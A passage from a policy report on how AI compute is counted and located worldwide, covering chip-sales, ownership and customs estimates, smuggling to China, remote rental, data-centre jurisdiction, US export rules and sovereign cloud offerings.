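The same error is easy to make with newer data. According to Globaia, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database had 13.9 million H100-equivalents running in September 2026 and would have 64 million by 2030 if every project finishes on schedule. One site in Shackelford County, Texas, had no capacity running and 4.2 million H100-equivalents projected when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reviewed it. Some trackers make the error less likely by reporting each stage separately. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute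 Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, splits Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, and counts a cluster only once when one company owns it and another rents it.

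## Chip sales, ownership and customs records

Cluster inventories miss any site that nobody has reported or photographed. Chips are harder to miss, because a handful of companies sell nearly all of them and most cross a border before they are used. Researchers can therefore estimate compute by adding up chip makers' sales, working out who bought the chips, or following shipments through customs. Sales data give a world total, ownership data divide it among companies, and customs records divide it among countries. Epoch AI has published a database of each. The ownership data build on the sales data, so errors in the sales data carry over.

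### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, but they do publish revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI gets from one to the other like this:

1. Take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from "compute", a category that covers chips and servers but leaves out networking equipment.
2. Deduct 1–5% for software and cloud services.
3. Split the rest among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia tells investors.
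4. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips.
5. Multiply that number by the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers relative to the H100's.

Spending is a poor guide to compute when countries buy different chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the US ban of April 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, since an H20 is equivalent to about a seventh of an H100. The same money would have bought about 640,000 H100s at 2024 prices.

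The weakest assumptions are the prices and the split between models, because Nvidia publishes neither in full. Reports of the H100's price range from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI could check its results against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who gave totals for sales outside China up to October 2025:

| Chips sold | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement |
|---|---|---|
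| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |

The model overestimates the number of older chips and underestimates the number of newer ones. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total is about 7% below what Huang's figures imply. That is close for a method that depends on estimated prices, though Huang gave round numbers.

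There is less evidence for other makers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements to investors. It estimates the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's likely profit margin. Amazon has disclosed its sales volumes for one chip, the Trainium2. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates of volume and has no revenue model of its own, so the Chinese part of the total is harder to check than the American part.

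On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million at the end of 2025. The January estimate probably relied on older data, since the Nvidia model used revenue figures only up to October.

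Any total of AI compute soon goes out of date. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

The H100-equivalent has limits too, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ considerably in what they can do with them, especially if one relies on Huawei's chips, whose performance in use may not match their rated speed.

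### Who bought the chips

Epoch AI divides the total among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates, press reports of large purchases and its own work on data centres. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them TPUs. Chinese companies' combined share had been falling and was just over 5%, less than that of any one of the top American companies.

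That leaves about 24% for everyone else, including the AI developer xAI, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI (CoreWeave is the largest), research organisations, and businesses that buy their own machines. This group also includes projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although Epoch AI believes companies own most of the machines.

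The weakest assumption is each buyer's share of Nvidia's sales. Evidence on the largest cloud companies is limited before 2024, and on Oracle before 2025. Epoch AI therefore runs simulations with many plausible shares and prices, and reports the median with a range. Google's TPU holdings, for example, could be from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Timing adds a smaller error, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later.

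Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train on, and Epoch AI credits those chips to the companies that rent them out: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and provides it to its customers.

The cloud censuses miss all of Meta's chips, since Meta has no cloud division. They also miss an unknown share of Google's, because Google divides its chips among its AI researchers, its search and advertising systems, and its cloud customers.

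These data don't show where the chips are. American companies run many of their cloud regions abroad, so a chip that Microsoft owns could be in Virginia or Ireland. Epoch AI left location out of the ownership data.

### Where the shipments land

Customs records can show where advanced AI chips go because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. A chip used anywhere else must leave Taiwan, and customs officials in both places should record its value. Chips that China makes for its own use don't cross a border, so Epoch AI adds estimates of Chinese production.

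Converting a customs value into H100-equivalents takes more guesswork than converting revenue. Customs records sort goods into broad categories and do not name chip models, so a researcher has to estimate how much of a category is AI hardware, which chips that hardware contains and what they cost.

Estimates of computing power from trade values depend on which chips were shipped. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. These systems would contain about 54,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, or about 100,000 if they were all racks of Blackwell chips at about $46,000 per chip. Any ordinary computers in the category would lower both figures.

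The weakest assumption in a customs-based estimate is that chips stay in the last country recorded as their destination, since goods often pass through one country on their way to another. Mexico supplied about a quarter of American imports of AI-related products in 2025, a category that also includes cooling and electrical equipment, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. Many of these imports are presumably servers that Mexican factories build around chips from Taiwan. A researcher who tracked the chips only to their first stop would count machines that run in Texas as part of Mexico's computing capacity.

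Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The estimate comes from its explorer of AI chip imports, released on 27 October 2026.

The American 72% covers all chips in the United States, including those owned by other companies such as CoreWeave, whereas the 71% owned by the five American companies includes chips in their data centres abroad.

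The American share was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the explorer's results. China received 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

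The customs-based shares look very different from the shares of cloud regions in the second Oxford census:

| | Accelerator-enabled regions, end of 2024 | Share of regions | Share of compute, 2022 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 20% | 72% |
| China | 22 | 17% | about 10% |
| All other countries | 84 | 64% | about 18% |

Nearly two-thirds of the regions are outside the United States and China, but less than a fifth of the compute is. Based on these shares, the United States has about 13 times as much compute per region as countries other than China. This ratio exaggerates the difference between actual cloud regions, because much of the American compute is in private clusters. The gap is still wide enough to support the view of experts in the first census, who expected American regions to hold more chips.

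Southeast Asia probably accounts for much of the remaining 18%. In the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire ranks Singapore third among the world's importers of AI chips, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. It is unclear whether he ranks them by total imports or by imports relative to the size of their economies, which would favour Singapore. All but Singapore were in the "Compute South" in 2023.

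### Why China has 5% in one estimate and 10% in the other

An ownership estimate and a location estimate can assign the same chip to different countries. Going by Epoch AI's descriptions of its data, five kinds of chip should count roughly as follows:

| Chip | By owner | By location |
|---|---|---|
| H20 that a Chinese company bought legally | China | China |
| Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia | China | China, through production estimates |
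| H100 in a Microsoft data centre in Ireland | Microsoft | Ireland |
| Nvidia chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents | The cloud company that owns it | Malaysia |
| Nvidia chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shanghai | China, but only in a separate estimate | China if its customs office recorded the arrival, otherwise probably Malaysia |

Huawei's chips count for China in both estimates, so they don't explain the gap, though they matter a great deal to both totals. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after official exports of Nvidia's chips to China paused. Still, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

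The most likely cause of the gap is chips that entered China without permission, which the 5% figure leaves out. Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad does not explain the gap, because neither estimate counts it as China's.

Epoch AI's smuggling report can be used to roughly check the ownership estimate. According to the report, 300,000 H100-equivalents is about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, and 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock. These figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of legal and domestic chips out of about 22 million worldwide, or about 5.5%, in line with the ownership estimate. Adding the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises China's share to 8.5%, and the low and high estimates give 7% and 13%. Smuggling could account for most of the gap if the customs data include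 the smuggled chips.

Some smaller differences have the same effect. Foreign companies run a few cloud regions in China, and the chips in them count towards China by location but not by owner. The April ownership estimate also covered only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, while Epoch AI now tracks sales by another Chinese designer, Cambricon.

Export licences are a poor substitute for sales, ownership or customs records because they record approvals, not shipments. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the US government approved 879,868 chips for Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. If each counted as one H100, they would have raised China's legal and domestic stock by almost three-quarters. But the disclosure marks large orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and others as not shipped.

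### Chips that go missing from the records

One country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports from it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At normal server prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 90,000 and 170,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the servers contained H100s or Blackwell chips.

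The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. Importing countries often record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where it is going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold to China through a third country could appear as Malaysian in China's records but not as an export to China in Malaysia's.

Other errors in trade data don't show up as gaps. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the shipment had gone through, it would have appeared in the trade data under the wrong category.

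The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte legally delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but the rack was later found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte traced it by its serial numbers, as The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports. A record of the original delivery would still place the chips in Malaysia.

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. For the supply end, it added up public allegations of chips diverted from legitimate buyers in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000.

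Epoch AI estimated the Chinese end by multiplying an estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000. Combining the estimates from both ends gave a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Epoch AI's weakest assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the smuggling, a figure it takes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allows for detection rates as low as 10%, but gives the upper limit as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

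Two cases account for 252,000 of the alleged 282,000, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

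Two other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap provides less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI adapted the think tank's method for counting sellers. Much of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up a larger share of the 2025 chips.

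The error from smuggling is about 3% of the world's compute, which is modest for the balance between the United States and China but matters much more for the countries the chips passed through. If the world outside the United States and China held about 18% of the stock at the end of 2025, it had about 4 million H100-equivalents. The median smuggling estimate is a sixth of that, and many of the known cases went through Southeast Asia. Customs-based totals for Malaysia in particular could therefore be well above what its data centres contain.

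### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

A chip can also stay where the records place it and still serve users in another country. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, writes in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that Nvidia chips can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Those chips appear under Malaysia in customs data and under the cloud company in ownership data. To credit them to China, a researcher needs a third measure, based on who uses the compute.

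ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for the first three come to about 1.9 million, which leaves about 0.9 million, or a third, for remote use. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

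The rented share of China's compute is the least settled figure. ChinaTalk estimated it at more than a third in April 2026 but had revised that to about a fifth by November, using a new model, according to its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that the share would be about 24% by the end of the year, with three-quarters of the data centres in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

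These shares understate how much renting matters for training. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the Chinese compute suitable for the most advanced models, because they are much larger than the clusters that Chinese companies build with domestic chips.

The Institute for Progress says remote use is difficult to measure because cloud companies and data centre developers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses. The Chinese companies also disclose very little. Trade records do not show remote use either, because a company that rents a chip in Johor does not import it.

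## Who runs the data centres, and whose law reaches them

When a Chinese company rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia from a Singaporean operator, four governments can claim some authority. Malaysia can claim it because the chip is there, Singapore because the operator is Singaporean, China because the customer is Chinese, and the United States because it sets conditions on the chips its companies design. The first Oxford census mapped only the host country's claim, so the map's value depends on how much influence that claim gives a government.

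### Why a host government might have a hold

Lehdonvirta and colleagues took the argument from two 2024 papers, one by Sastry and colleagues and the other by Heim and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues found compute easier to govern than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Governments can see, measure and restrict compute because it is physical hardware. Training a large model takes many chips in a building that draws megawatts of power, and that building has to be in some country.

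Heim and colleagues suggested that the country's government could make the company that runs the data centre check each training job when the developer's algorithms and data arrive, since every job passes through that company. The company would keep records for the government, verify who the developer is, and refuse or limit work that breaks the rules.

Regulating AI through data centres appeals most to countries that have no other way to influence it. The United States can regulate many leading developers directly because they are American, and the European Union can set conditions for selling to its large market. Most countries can do neither, but every state has authority over what stands on its territory, and this is the easiest kind of authority to enforce. Norway already requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

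### What weakens it

Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that developers outside the United States could usually send training jobs to American regions without much loss of performance, unless their data had to stay where it was. One expert told them about European organisations that needed to train models on the scale of GPT-4 with data they could not take out of Europe. A European host country could impose its rules on these organisations, but not on developers who are free to train elsewhere.

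Developers would find it much harder to avoid the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute. Hosting gives the US government the most leverage of any government, but it needs that leverage least, because it could regulate most of the leading developers even if they trained abroad.

A host country may also have little leverage over a foreign operator, which decides for itself where to build. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey, that OpenAI unilaterally shelved its Stargate project in Britain, although the project was part of the government's plans for domestic AI.

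Malaysia has the opposite problem. It has attracted many operators, but its government knows little about what they do. In November 2026 its trade ministry said it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to report such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some could not have reported much anyway, because colocation companies rent out space, power and cooling for other companies' machines and may not know who uses the chips.

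Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, and its digital ministry expects to present a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The GPU disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls, so US rules will determine which imports are disclosed to Malaysian officials. Strict regulation could also put a lot of investment at risk. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports.

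### Training chips and inference chips

The two kinds of chip give a host country different kinds of influence. A host could set conditions on training that would affect the model in every country that uses it. But it can impose them only until the training run ends. After that, the developer can copy the finished model to another country and the host has no further say.

Inference continues for as long as people use a model, and some of it has to run near users to avoid delay. A host country can therefore keep setting conditions on which systems run on its territory. Those conditions affect only the requests that local machines handle, and users can still reach many services that run abroad.

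Cloud companies already let customers confine inference to chosen countries or regions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI models in use, rates these settings as ready to deploy. Amazon and Google offer them region by region, while Anthropic's own service has only two options, the United States or anywhere. A government could require companies to use such settings to process its citizens' data only within the country. This would work in a country with suitable chips, but in the "Compute Desert" it would come close to a ban on cloud AI.

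### Territory and nationality

International law recognises several grounds on which a state can claim jurisdiction. The territorial principle covers conduct that takes place within the state's borders or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers the state's own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. A Microsoft data centre in Ireland is therefore subject to Irish law, and also to some American law because Microsoft is an American company.

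The best-known law of the second sort is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American law enforcement agencies to issue warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say that China's National Intelligence Law may reach abroad in a similar way. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) states more definitely that both countries have passed laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

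These laws deal with data. A warrant could make Microsoft produce files from its Irish servers, but it would not let American officials approve or halt a training run there. To govern training abroad in this way, the United States would need further rules requiring its cloud companies to keep records of training runs, check what developers told them and enforce limits. Richardson and colleagues think American jurisdiction over the companies could support such rules, though Washington would probably have to negotiate them with the host countries.

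Several governments can have a claim on the same data centre, but how much control each has depends on its power to enforce that claim, on agreements between governments and on whether the company cooperates. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) argues that a cloud's physical location may not matter much to a customer, since another country's law can apply to it anyway. That is reasonable for stored data, which an American company can retrieve from its headquarters. Location matters more for training compute, because only the host country can send inspectors into the building or cut off its electricity.

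### Counting the operators

The second Oxford census counted 87 accelerator-enabled regions run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones, regardless of size. Richardson and colleagues tried to account for size by building a database of data centre projects outside the United States, recording who operated each one and, where possible, how much it cost.

The researchers searched 193 countries in the second and third quarters of 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked every entry by hand, and turned to Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. A company counted as an operator if it ran the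 data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

The detailed results are in the appendix to an earlier version, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025):

| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China and abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
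| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

(The columns do not all add up to 100% because of rounding.)

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. Chinese companies' projects outside China made up 6% of the total by number and only 1% by value. American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries and Chinese companies in eight, with Chinese operators concentrated in parts of Africa and South Asia. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators.

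Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the data centres by value. That figure is the sum of the American and Chinese shares, so it appears to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Counting those companies, which hold about 4% of the value, as domestic gives 49% foreign and 15% domestic.

The projects with no identified operator matter more than this correction because they account for 36% of the value. If domestic companies ran all of them, the domestic share would be 51% and foreign companies would no longer be ahead. If American companies ran all of them, the American share would be 84%. The researchers suggest that many of these projects were still at the planning stage and had not announced an operator. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had about 75% of the value.

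### Money as a measure of compute

Richardson and colleagues used investment value because few projects published their number of chips. They assumed that each dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere, but acknowledged that bulk discounts, construction wages and shipping costs make this untrue.

Differences in chips are probably a larger source of error. A data centre for storing files and one for training models can cost the same but differ enormously in AI compute. Even money spent entirely on AI chips can buy very different amounts of compute, as the H20 sales to China showed. The projects also date from different years, and a dollar bought much less compute in 2020 than in 2024.

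The database does not list an investment value for many projects. If Chinese companies publish less about theirs, a ranking by value will understate their share, and the researchers think their figures for Chinese companies are too low for this reason. A 5% share does look small for companies that ran 39 of the 132 regions in the second Oxford census. Planned projects add uncertainty too, since the team found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of projects overall and 30% of those in Malaysia.

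Value is still a better guide than the number of projects, since a single entry can be anything from a small server room to a campus with several buildings. The American lead by value is so wide that even large errors would not erase it. The exact percentages are not reliable, and they describe 2024, before many of the largest projects in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

The researchers also estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could reach through either principle. Synergy Research Group put 54% of capacity inside the United States in 2025, and American companies operated 48% of the value elsewhere, so

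0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

Using the 56% for AI projects raises the result to 80%. The calculation is conservative in counting every unidentified operator as non-American, but the true figure would be lower if Chinese data centres are missing from the data.

The 54% covers data centres for every purpose. For AI compute alone, Epoch AI puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%. If American companies ran none of the compute in China and 56% of the remaining 18%, the US government could reach about 82% of the total. This is close to the earlier result, but both calculations rely on the same uncertain 56%.

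### The exporter's hold

The chips are usually American even where neither the host nor the operator is. Every AI project in the database for which Richardson and colleagues found GPU information used American designs. They argued that operators could complement export controls by regulating chips that have already been delivered. In November 2026, the US government extended its export controls to some chips that had already been delivered.

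Before then, US rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but had left unclear whether they could rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Since October 2023 it had also banned shipments to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, without saying whether this covered rented compute. In May 2026 it made clear that the restrictions on buying applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

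The new rule covers rented compute directly. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and works like this:

1. Add up the computing power that a data centre provides to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, including their foreign subsidiaries. Linked data centres count as one.
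2. If the total exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power, anyone who knowingly supplies the data centre with advanced chips needs a licence. This applies anywhere in the world.
3. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later begins to serve such companies above the threshold, the change of use also needs a licence.
4. Data centres that were already serving them at that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

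The third step is the most unusual because it lets the rule apply to chips already installed, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Exporters have to ask about a data centre's customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

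*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That many chips would need almost 11 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies well below frontier scale. It treats training and inference the same, and exempts only systems that do nothing but recommend products or content.

Another part of the rule depends on the operator's nationality. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. An economist in Singapore told The Business Times (*US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*) that two companies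 in the same building could now face quite different rules because of where their headquarters are.

US chip curbs could change who runs the region's data centres. Companies with American headquarters account for only about 30% of the power contracted by Malaysian data centres, and the other users are "less clear", according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. If they are right, more of Malaysia's compute will come under American jurisdiction through its operators as well as its chips.

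The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power, and Congress has not passed such a law. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that renting out the chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that such rentals were legal until the new rule came out.

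American officials cannot simply enter a data centre in Johor, so they enforce the rules indirectly, mainly by threatening to cut off chip sales to operators that disobey. BIS says it may also impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

American pressure can work through the host government. On 24 November the United States blacklisted the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities. At the direction of Malaysia's trade ministry, operators were then told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysia was using its own authority over its territory to enforce an American decision. This American influence will weaken if operators find good substitutes for American chips, a possibility Richardson and colleagues raise.

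### What a "sovereign cloud" changes

Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company, rents out Nvidia GPUs through what it calls a "sovereign AI platform". The service runs in Singapore and serves only Singapore, mainly public bodies and research agencies. Using a local operator removes one source of foreign legal authority over the service, but the United States still has some control through the chips. Singtel expects to need American licences for the chips and has said it will work with the Singaporean government to get them.

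Cloud companies increasingly sell "sovereign" products to governments and businesses that worry about depending on foreigners. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the offers from Microsoft, Google and AWS into three types:

| Type | Who runs it | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical controls on an ordinary cloud | The American provider | Data stay in a chosen area, and the customer can hold the encryption keys | American jurisdiction over the provider |
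| Partner-operated cloud | A local company, using the provider's technology | The local company controls access to the data | Dependence on the provider's software and on foreign chips |
| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | The system can keep running when cut off from the provider's network | Dependence on foreign technology and chips |

The survey relies on company announcements, so it describes the products better than it tests them. Stanford's AI institute, which published it, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of its four authors consults for Google. Even so, Meinhardt and colleagues find that the products often change how a country depends on these companies and sometimes deepen that dependence.

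Customers worry that a foreign government might obtain their data or have their service cut off. Technical controls help protect the data. For example, a customer of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time, leaving Microsoft unable to read the files. But keys cannot keep a service running if the US government orders Microsoft to suspend it. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any such order in Europe through the courts, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an admission that the companies could be subject to one.

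In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs an American provider's technology. In France, the defence and technology group Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, while the telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini run Bleu on Microsoft's. The aim is for the data to be held by a company that the CLOUD Act does not cover. AWS kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries. Residents of the European Union run it, but the United States can still claim authority over the parent company.

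These hybrids are hard to classify in a census of providers by nationality. S3NS would count as French by ownership, but it could not operate for long without Google's software.

Governments mostly use disconnected clouds for defence and intelligence. These clouds offer the best protection against a sudden cut-off, though Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how separate some of them are and whether European defence agencies would remain exposed.

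Customers who buy any of these products are still dealing with the companies they want to depend on less. AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the world's cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

Nvidia offers a way around them with its "AI factories", complete computing centres that it often sells to national telecoms companies. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with such projects in June 2026. A country that buys one can own the building, run the machines and keep the data at home, but it has to buy the next generation of chips from Nvidia, which needs the US government's permission to sell them to some buyers. US export controls on Nvidia's chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, which was to be a national machine inside the country.

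## Interviews and economic models: why training compute gathers in few places

Counts of regions, chips and operators show where training compute is, but not why it is there. If the United States leads because new chips take time to reach other countries, the gap should shrink as deliveries catch up. The gap could last if the cause is that large clusters are cheaper to build in a few places and the first ones happened to be American. The Oxford team asked ten experts about the cause during its first census, and in 2026 several groups of researchers modelled where data centres are profitable.

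### Ten informants and five explanations

Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed two people who worked on policy, three at hyperscale providers and five researchers. They found these people by snowball sampling, starting with their own contacts and asking them to suggest others. Each interview covered a prepared set of topics, and the team then looked for common themes in the transcripts. Together, the interviews and the census suggested five explanations.

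US export controls are the obvious reason for China's shortage of new chips. Chinese providers imported some A100s before the controls took effect and could never legally buy H100s, but they could still buy V100s, which most of their GPU regions offered. Brazil and Switzerland also had no A100s in 2023, though export controls didn't block sales of the chip to either country.

New chips may also spread slowly. Nvidia, an American company, has its strongest distribution networks at home, so American regions may get each new generation of chips first. One informant said, "I would assume that almost all [GPUs] come to North American regions first", but expected Europe to have significant clusters by then.

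Another explanation is early demand combined with economies of scale. One informant said that very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so a provider gains little by spreading training clusters around the world: "you want to have a critical mass of compute in some location". A cluster also has to stay busy to earn back its cost, which is easier when many customers share it. The first large group of companies training big models was in the United States, so the clusters went there. As demand grew elsewhere, developers could send their jobs to the American clusters, and providers had little reason to build new ones abroad. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an early accident of location keeps its effect after the original reason has gone.

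Inference gains more than training does from being close to users, and moving data over long distances costs money, so providers spread inference chips more widely. This could explain why older chips were in more countries. In October 2023, 27 countries had cloud regions with V100s, 17 with A100s, and two with H100s.

Finally, some data cannot be sent abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues noticed that Japan, Britain and France each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, and suggested that legal or political obstacles to sending data to the United States had created local demand for training chips. These counts are tiny, though, and France had only one region of each type.

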